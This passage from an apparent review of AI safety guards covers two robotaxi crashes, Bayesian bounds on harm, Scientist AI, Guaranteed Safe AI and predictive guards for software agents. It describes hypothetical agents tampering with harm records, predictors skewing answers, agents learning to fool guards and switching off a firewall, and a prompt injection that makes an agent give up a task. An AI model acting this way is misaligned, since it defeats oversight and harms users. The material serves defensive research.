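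Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent calculated that it could have done so by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. But Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, about two seconds earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile, because at the earlier moment the car was about 23 m from the point of impact and travelling at 17.6 mph, so braking at 1.3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. Exponent's claim that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her is better supported, because people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

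*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises the review for switching between these standards, sometimes judging the car as a machine with superior reactions and sometimes as an ordinary driver. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also points out that the car had earlier sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rules on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into the lane.

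### A pull-over with a person under the car

After the impact, the software had to decide between an emergency stop and pulling over to the outermost lane, away from traffic. The choice depended partly on where the car had been hit, which the software worked out from tracking data from just before the collision. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that most of her body was hidden from the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

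The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, despite the mistake about the side impact.

The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected but never tracked them. The car stopped after a monitor found that one of its wheels was turning at a different speed from the others. Koopman notes that it could otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

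In this second stage, the software had the wrong location for her. Its intermittent classification of her didn't affect this stage, because after a collision it treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it was already responding as if it had hit one.

The industry calls the result of such a pull-over a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the option with the least risk. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the choice can go wrong:

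- If the car stays in its lane until somebody checks the scene, there is a 0.1% chance that another vehicle hits it, with a severity of 0.3. The risk is 0.0003.
- If the car moves, there is a 1% chance that the person is underneath and not at the side, with a severity of 0.5. The risk is 0.005.

Staying is about 17 times safer than moving, even though the software estimates a 99% chance that moving would be harmless. If the software rounds 99% up to 100%, the estimated risk of moving falls to zero and the car pulls over. With these numbers, moving would be safer only if the chance that someone is underneath the car were below 0.06%.

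California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not told it about the dragging when they met the day after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### Which part of the reasoning failed

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | Wrong labels, and no speed or direction after most changes of label | Pedestrian placed at the side of the car, and the lane edge wrong on the map |
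| Domain model | Unknown objects stay still, bicycles follow lanes, and pedestrians aren't expected to cross away from crosswalks | No allowance for a collision between two other road users |
| Rules | No hard braking if it would only make a collision less severe | After a side collision with a person, the car may move without confirming where they are |
| Response | One-second delay, slow build-up of braking and a late alarm | Late braking, then moving off before anyone could check the scene |

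Some of these errors could go in more than one row. For example, discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions left a gap in Uber's local model, but the harm came through the predictions that relied on those positions.

In Tempe, better perception would have helped. The NTSB says that the software never recognised the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian because it was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also accepts that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system, and faults Uber for not planning for such mistakes. Uber should have expected this one, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its safety drivers to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks.

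Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. This version recognised her correctly, predicted that she would cross and had new braking rules, so the simulation doesn't show which improvement was necessary. The straight-line calculation suggests that keeping her earlier positions would have been enough even with the wrong labels.

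A simpler system would probably have helped too. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. A distance rule such as RSS would have been less useful if it had relied on the speeds from Uber's tracker.

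A car that brakes more readily will sometimes brake hard when it doesn't need to. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB says a brief delay may be reasonable from a technical point of view, but it doesn't say how many false alarms would be acceptable at 45 mph, the question Uber's engineers had been trying to answer.

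In San Francisco, a simple rule could have prevented the dragging without better perception: after hitting anything that might be a person, stay still until somebody has checked. The car had detected a collision and was treating the object as a person, so it had enough information to follow this rule. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. In this crash, they connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Cruise's own reviewers agreed that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

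Waiting would leave some cars blocking traffic after harmless bumps. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxi breakdowns in San Francisco may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. Neither he nor Exponent estimates how often a car would wait unnecessarily. Exponent's assignment excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture, and the firm did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

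The rule would not have prevented the first impact. To avoid it, the car needed to slow down when the pedestrian was in danger in the next lane, or at least when the Nissan hit her. Koopman argues that a safety driver might have slowed the car and would have been expected to prevent the dragging. The Tempe crash suggests that a safety driver's ability to intervene depends heavily on whether they are paying attention.

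The wheel monitor that ended the dragging could work without recognising a person or locating her. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend backing up AI with simpler or different safeguards for this kind of reason, though this one triggered only after the car had dragged her for about four seconds.

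## Proposals for a guaranteed limit on the probability of harm

In both crashes, the software acted on a single, wrong account of the scene. A guard that considered several accounts could check what an action would do if one of the less likely ones were true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to turn this idea into a guarantee. They looked for an upper limit on the probability of harm that a guard can calculate while the system runs, and that very likely holds even though nobody knows which account is true. The guard would reject any action for which this limit is too high.

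### Three theories about a flask

A *theory*, in their setting, is a complete world model. It gives a probability for everything the system might observe and, for each action, a probability of harm. The system starts with a *prior*, which is a weight for each theory, and updates it as data arrive. The result is the *posterior*:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)$$

Here $\tau$ is a theory, $D$ is the data so far, and $P_\tau(D)$ is the probability of those data under the theory. The posteriors of all the theories add up to 1.

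Suppose a laboratory robot is about to heat a flask and has three theories about what is in it. They started with equal priors, and earlier evidence has led to these posteriors (all the numbers are invented):

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of an explosion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Unstable | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Volatile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The weighted average chance of an explosion across the three theories is about 3%. This is below the guard's 5% limit, so a guard that averages lets the robot heat the flask. If the volatile theory is true, that guard has allowed an action with a 50% chance of an explosion.

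Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm works like a vote, and it fails when the right member is in the minority. The highest estimate from any member can't be too low, since one of them is right. But a large enough committee will usually include someone who expects disaster, so the guard also needs a way to decide which theories are plausible enough to count.

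Averaging is reasonable if the posteriors are well calibrated, since about 3% of the actions with a 3% estimate will then cause an explosion. The cautious approach is meant to give a limit that holds under whichever theory is true, but it may lead the robot to refuse to heat a flask that is probably harmless.

### When the observations are independent

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It also assumes that the true theory, $\tau^*$, is on a finite or countable list and has a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories on the list make identical predictions. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as observations accumulate, and from some point on it stays higher than that of any other theory.

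The proof uses a theorem that the mathematician J. L. Doob published in 1949. Under this theorem, the posterior settles on the true theory, except possibly when that theory belongs to a group whose total prior is zero. On a countable list, a theory with a prior above zero can't belong to that group.

The guard picks the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$, the one with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

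$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

where $H$ is harm and $x$ is the situation together with the action under consideration. This takes only a little algebra. The cautious theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its posterior is no larger, so its predicted harm must be at least as large. In the example, the volatile theory has the highest product. The guard therefore uses 50% and rejects the action.

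The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes. Suppose the robot first heats tiny samples in a shielded chamber, and each sample is as likely to explode as the flask. If the volatile theory is true, there is a one in eight chance that none of the first three samples explodes. The volatile theory's posterior would then fall to 0.7%, and the unstable theory would have the highest product. The guard would use 2% and allow an action whose true risk is 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true theory doesn't yet have the highest posterior.

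### When each observation depends on earlier ones

A robot's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The second group of results drops that assumption. They no longer promise that the true theory will come out on top, only that its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad \text{at every time } t$$

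where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$. With $\delta$ = 0.01 and a prior of one third, there is at least a 99% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below 1 in 300.

The proof relies on the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average if the data come from that theory. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point. Ville's inequality, from 1939, is the formal statement of this limit.

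It follows directly that the true probability of harm is at most the highest product in the table divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. In the example, this bound is 0.025 divided by 1/300, or 7.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A better bound comes from keeping a set of plausible theories and using the highest risk that any of them predicts. The guard ranks the theories by posterior. A theory belongs to the set $I_\alpha$ if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

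$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D_t) \le \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} P(H \mid x, \tau, D_t)$$

This holds because the true theory's posterior stays above $\alpha$, and the total the guard compares it with can't exceed 1. The true theory is therefore always in the set, so the highest risk in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

The choice of $\alpha$ determines when the guard allows the flask to be heated. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the volatile theory falls outside the set, so the guard uses 2% and allows heating, but the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 70%. A 99% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.003. The volatile theory is then in the set, and the guard refuses to heat the flask until five samples in a row have stayed quiet.

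The 99% guarantee covers the robot's whole history, so it can hold even though five quiet samples in a row happen about 3% of the time if the volatile theory is true. The history also includes the earlier evidence that cut the theory's posterior from 33% to 5%, which would also have been unlikely if the theory were true.

The set also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose $H$ means that harm happened under one theory, and that the system recorded harm under another. While the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so data gathered in that period cannot distinguish them. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both will very probably still be in the set when an agent can first disable the recording. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guard can block even the first attempt.

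### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. A lever's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and individual rewards vary around that average. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, which they set at the average reward they would expect from the best lever. Each pull of a lever whose average equals the threshold therefore has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The researchers designed the game to imitate a conflict between profit and safety.

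Each of the $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each. They compared a guard based on each of the two theorems with a guard that averages over the theories and a "cheating" guard that knows the true theory. Each guard rejected levers whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit.

With a low limit, the averaging guard prevented all explosions and the cheating guard prevented nearly all of them. With a limit of 10% per pull, even the cheating guard let many episodes end in an explosion, because 25 pulls at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one.

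The guard based on the second theorem rejected almost every lever when $\alpha$ was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, and it rarely rejected any when $\alpha$ was near 1. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The guard based on the first theorem was about as cautious as the second was at low $\alpha$, although the game violated the first theorem's assumption of independent observations.

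The cautious guards therefore didn't clearly outperform a simple average. The values of $\alpha$ that worked reasonably well were probably too high for the theorem to guarantee anything. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. At that level, the guard would probably reject almost everything.

In tests with larger values of $\alpha$, the second theorem's estimate was higher than the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer levers. For levers with a true risk of 50%, where a guard most needs an accurate estimate, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low.

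### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applied this caution to the rules as well as to the world model. It proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own and could serve as a guard for AI agents. The guard would block an action if its probability of breaking the safety rules was too high under any plausible interpretation of them. It would consider multiple interpretations because a complete list of unacceptable behaviours would be impossibly long, so any written rule leaves room for interpretation.

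Another danger is that the predictor itself might distort its answers to bring about some outcome. It might, for instance, keep reporting that a harmful plan is safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a safety case against this. It relies on two features of the training:

- The training data distinguish facts from claims. "The supplier wrote that the solvent is safe" goes in as a fact about the supplier, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the solvent is safe.
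- Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions by what happened after they put them into use.

The central result is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All the predictors that could exist before training are grouped by how well they would score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a million.

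The theorem doesn't show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely by chance. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they are much harder to check than the inequality.

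This safety case also covers a different kind of failure than the 2024 bounds do. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a robot underestimating the risk of heating a flask. The 2026 guard compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, using a single posterior probability for each. In the flask example, it would start from the 3% average instead of the cautious 50%, although its designers allow for a safety margin to cover approximation errors.

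Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Iulian Serban, a senior director at LawZero, called it "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". But the safety case does not cover prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the system reads), other adversarial questions, or deployments in which several predictors interact. It also gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for the step that separates facts from claims.

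By late 2026, LawZero had published theory and some laboratory studies but not demonstrated a working guard. One study listed on LawZero's research page found that when language models' internal activations were disturbed, the models could often tell which sentence had been affected. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guard that companies could attach to existing models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero has $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to show its first working products in 2027.

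### Guaranteed Safe AI

The Bayesian guard is one example of a broader approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, defines the approach by three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a numerical limit showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. ARIA, a British government research agency where Dalrymple worked, has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

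Proponents of a guaranteed limit on the probability of harm first point to the limits of testing. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Proponents also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers developed a better theory of why bridges fail.

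The approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works internally, because the verifier can check each output before the system acts on it. How strong the guarantee is depends on all three parts, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each one on its own scale:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
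| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Randomised tests based on a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
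| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
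| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The theorems about ACAS X would be at about level 9, but their specification would be at level 3 because they prove only one limited property. A level-5 world model is the strongest, even though it contains nothing, because the proof makes no assumptions about the world. For example, a program that sorts lists correctly does so in every possible world. Nobody could prove that a car will avoid pedestrians without making assumptions about the world.

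A system can use a strict model of its own hardware and a looser one of the people around it. The world model can specify a range of behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. RSS treats the front car's braking similarly, and in both cases a wider range makes the proof more reliable and the system more cautious.

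Dalrymple and colleagues' examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. For code, the specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one without adding certain security flaws, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For the climate, the AI would propose geoengineering, and the world model would have to predict how the climate responds. The problems are so different that success with the first would be little evidence that the approach would work for the second.

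### Too many theories to compute

The slot machine example has only 1,024 theories, few enough for an ordinary computer to update the probability of each one. With 100 features instead of ten, there would be about $10^{30}$. A realistic world model would have far more, so no system could calculate the posterior exactly.

Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network in advance to approximate the posterior, so that the guard can get estimates quickly. More training should bring the estimates closer to the exact values. But the stronger bound requires the set of plausible theories, and they acknowledge that finding this set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They also list as an open problem that the agent might learn which actions make the network underestimate harm.

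The 2026 safety case adds that the guard can leave a margin for error and decline to answer when it is too uncertain. That works if somebody knows how large the error can be. The formal accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit, so they don't show how large the error can be in a real system.

### The true theory may be missing

The bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise, using a fair coin and two wrong theories about it. For example, the theories could be that the coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it does so 30% of the time. When there have been five more heads than tails, the posterior odds are 69 to 1 for the first theory. When there have been five more tails than heads, they are 69 to 1 for the second. Because the difference between heads and tails keeps wandering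 in both directions, the system will forever switch between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

They reply that the first result still holds in a weaker form. If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior can concentrate on the theories whose predictions are closest to it. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm. If the flask would give off a toxic gas and none of the three theories predicts gas, choosing the most cautious one doesn't help.

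Another suggestion is to reason with partial theories, much as people tell each other stories about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything. How to do this is also an open problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a simpler backup if any appear. This protects against errors that show up before they cause harm. In Tempe, the changing labels were such a sign for several seconds, but Uber's software had no suitable response.

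### Harm is hard to specify

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this, but somebody would then have to read its beliefs out of a neural network. Developers could use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of complaints. That might work until the AI starts optimising for it and finds harmful advice that doesn't lead to complaints.

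The 2024 guard doesn't require developers to write a definition of harm, because it can learn one from data. Bengio and colleagues leave the production of those data to future work. The Scientist AI proposal handles ambiguity by considering every plausible interpretation, but almost any action might break some interpretation of a vague rule. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't prevent the guard from being far too cautious. A mentor might remedy this by demonstrating harmless actions, so that the system can rule out theories that wrongly predict harm.

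Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and so face the same difficulty. This is a fair point when comparing methods, but it doesn't make the specification any easier to write. Their more practical suggestion is to start with narrow rules, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens. That rule is much easier to specify than one against making anything harmful, which would need a model of how molecules affect the human body.

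### A proof holds only for the model

A proof shows that a system is safe if the world behaves as the model says. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error probability of 0.1% per step, the chance of avoiding any error is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. Even a flawless proof could therefore give only a weak guarantee over a long period. This is one reason for proposing to verify a system for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes again.

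Proponents mainly reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with a world model these are at least written down where others can challenge them. They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This second argument is less convincing. An AI's predictions might be accurate enough for its plans to succeed but not in a form anyone can audit. And a system can cause harm because its predictions are poor, as Uber's self-driving system did.

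In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews the research on world models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish their safety, because errors can also enter at other steps. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn models that can be formally analyzed from the start. It cites methods that measure how much a simplified model differs from the original, but presents the complete system as a vision for future research.

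Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They argue that preventing faults requires a thorough understanding of a system, its requirements and its surroundings, which is currently infeasible for machine learning. Part of this objection is mistaken, since the verifier can check an AI's outputs without anyone understanding how the AI produced them. But for most of the ambitious applications, the world model would itself be a product of machine learning, and the objection fully applies to it.

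The two groups agree more about smaller projects. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that secure logins, remote off-switches and geofencing may be feasible even if the most ambitious parts of their agenda aren't. The guard that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for an AI-flown aircraft is also a geofence.

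## Guards that predict what a software agent's action will lead to

A *software agent* is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and clicking buttons. No check on its actions is as simple as a geofence, which can keep an aircraft inside its airspace just by checking its position. Most guards for software agents judge each proposed action by how dangerous it looks at the time. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, call these guards reactive and describe an action that such a guard would probably allow.

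An agent is setting up a Python project on somebody's computer. The project's instructions don't tell it to create a virtual environment, which would keep its Python version separate from everything else. To get the code running, the agent proposes changing the Python version that the whole computer uses. This can break the package manager and other important services that depend on the old version, although it looks like a harmless upgrade. Repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

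A reactive guard could enforce a written rule against changing the system's Python version. Predictive guards are meant for the many similar cases that nobody has thought of.

Other harms build up over several steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document. To catch this, a guard needs a memory of earlier steps at least as much as a forecast.

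### SafePred: a forecast in words

SafePred, published in February 2026, uses a large language model as its world model. Its rules, which Chen and colleagues call safety policies, come from written documents. A language model extracts the prohibitions and merges duplicates. The designers add one general rule, that every action must serve the user's task. For each decision, the system goes through these steps:

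1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
2. For each action, the guard's language model receives a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the rules.
3. The model describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by making a later step impossible.
4. It lists the rules that the action would break and explains why.
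5. A fixed function turns this list into a risk score.
6. If any action scores at or below the threshold, the agent carries out one of those actions. Otherwise the guard writes advice, the agent revises its plan, and the process starts again.

The number of attempts is limited. As published, the algorithm doesn't specify what happens after the last one fails.

In one recorded case, a user asked the agent to indent nine lines of code. The file contained a prompt injection that told the agent to stop immediately, and the agent proposed giving up. SafePred predicted that the screen would stay the same and the task would remain unfinished. It found that giving up broke two rules, one against obeying injected instructions and one about serving the task, and scored the action 0.8. It advised the agent to ignore the message, select the lines and press Tab.

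The long-term forecast is a single judgement about the task, made without simulating the steps in between. Chen and colleagues chose this because errors accumulate over a long simulation and an attacker might insert new text at any point. The score also doesn't account for probability. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a file could break the same rule as an action that will almost certainly lose it, and so get the same score.

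### How SafePred performed

Chen and colleagues used two benchmarks. OS-Harm consists of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, some with injected instructions and others in which the agent may cause harm through its own mistakes. WASP plants malicious instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages. GPT-4o was the agent in every test. SafePred's strongest competitor, HarmonyGuard, is a reactive guard that checks the agent's output against written rules and suggests corrections. Both guards ran on the language model Qwen3-Max.

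| Protection | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules given to the agent | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The OS-Harm results cover 100 tasks, and the WASP percentages are consistent with a total of 84 tasks. On each benchmark, SafePred therefore followed the rules on four more tasks than the next-best method. Its gain in finished tasks was larger, and the guard's advice probably accounts for most of that gain. When Chen and colleagues asked guards only to label recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% and 89.4% for two reactive guards.

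These results provide little evidence about delayed harm, which SafePred was built to address. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guard, in all 44 with SafePred, and in 41 with SafePred but no long-term forecast. With a general safety prompt, it also followed the rules in all 44 but finished only one task. The paper gives SafePred a 35% success rate on these tasks, the same figure as for all 100, but its other totals imply that the agent finished 11 of the 44 (25%), compared with 10 without a guard. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

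They also trained a much smaller model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 forecasts that larger models had written for OS-Harm tasks. On OS-Harm, the agent then followed the rules in 94% of tasks and finished 23%, one task more than with no guard. Because the training examples came from the same benchmark, this result doesn't show how the small model would handle unfamiliar tasks. The small model was also barely faster than the large one, with an average delay of 212.5 seconds compared with 232.6, while the agent alone took 78.5.

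SafePred depends on the agent using its advice well. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an independent test, found that agents often change their actions after a forecast without becoming safer.

### Training the forecast and removing tools

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to make forecasts that are useful for its decisions. Training rewards forecasts for matching what happened next and for helping the guard reach the right verdict. On a benchmark of long computer tasks, 21.1% of attacks succeeded with a version trained without forecasting, and 7.5% succeeded with the full guard. When the guard was given the real future in place of its forecast, the rate was 5.3%, so perfect forecasts would have helped only a little more on that benchmark.

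*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that can intervene before the agent has chosen an action. The guard runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools and predicts the state after the current action. If that state is unsafe, the guard blocks the action. It also removes any tool that could cause irreversible harm from that state. For example, an agent with administrator access might switch off a firewall to keep its connection. If the guard removes the tool for doing this, the agent can still open the particular ports it needs. *SeerGuard* (2026), a guard for agents that operate phones, first screens the user's instruction and then forecasts the result of each action on the screen.

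### DreamGuard: a forecast in numbers

Lin and colleagues found that SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds to check an action. Their own guard, DreamGuard, published in August 2026, takes 25 milliseconds on average because it doesn't generate text.

A language model first converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small *recurrent network*, which updates a stored summary whenever new input arrives, then keeps track of the run. This summary is the *latent state*. Its size stays the same however long the run becomes, which is why the guard stays fast. Given a proposed action, the network predicts the next latent state and calculates two scores from it:

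- The immediate-hazard score estimates whether the action itself would cause harm.
- The prefix-risk score estimates whether the run so far is heading towards harm.

Lin and colleagues first trained the network to predict a numerical summary of what the agent would observe next. They then trained it to predict the two scores, using runs in which the first hazardous action was labeled. The target for the prefix-risk score is 1 at that action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps.

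At runtime, the guard smooths the prefix-risk score in two ways, with a running average that gradually discounts older steps and with a plain average of the last few. It combines these with the immediate-hazard score using a *noisy-or* rule:

$$S = 1 - (1 - w_1 p_{\text{haz}})(1 - w_2 p_{\text{run}})(1 - w_3 p_{\text{last}})$$

The weights $w$ set how much each score counts. If they are all 1 and the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, then $S$ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.62, so several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Noisy-or gives a true probability when the signals have independent causes. Here two of the signals are averages of the same score, so $S$ is better used to rank runs by how worrying they are.

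DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it holds the action if $S$ reaches a second threshold and lets it pass if not. A hold interrupts the run for a more cautious response, but DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action.

### Setting thresholds from safe runs

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by *conformal calibration*, which uses past examples to limit how often an alarm will be false. They record the highest score in each of $n$ safe runs and sort these from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

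$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 safe runs and a target of 10%, $k$ is 18. If a new safe run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places among the old and new scores. It exceeds the 18th old score only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. With only 19 runs, no threshold chosen this way can promise a rate below 5%.

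The limit on false alarms holds however poor the guard's scores are, because it depends only on their order. A guard that gave random scores would have the same limit, so it doesn't guarantee how many unsafe runs the guard will catch.

The guarantee also requires that the calibration runs weren't used for anything else. Lin and colleagues appear to have also used theirs to choose the weights in the noisy-or rule. If so, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold. A more serious problem is that new runs may come from a different source. All the calibration runs came from SafetyDrift, a collection of agent runs in which risk builds up gradually. On other SafetyDrift runs, DreamGuard raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe cases. With the same thresholds, it did so in 29.4% of safe cases on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that use tools.

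### How DreamGuard performed

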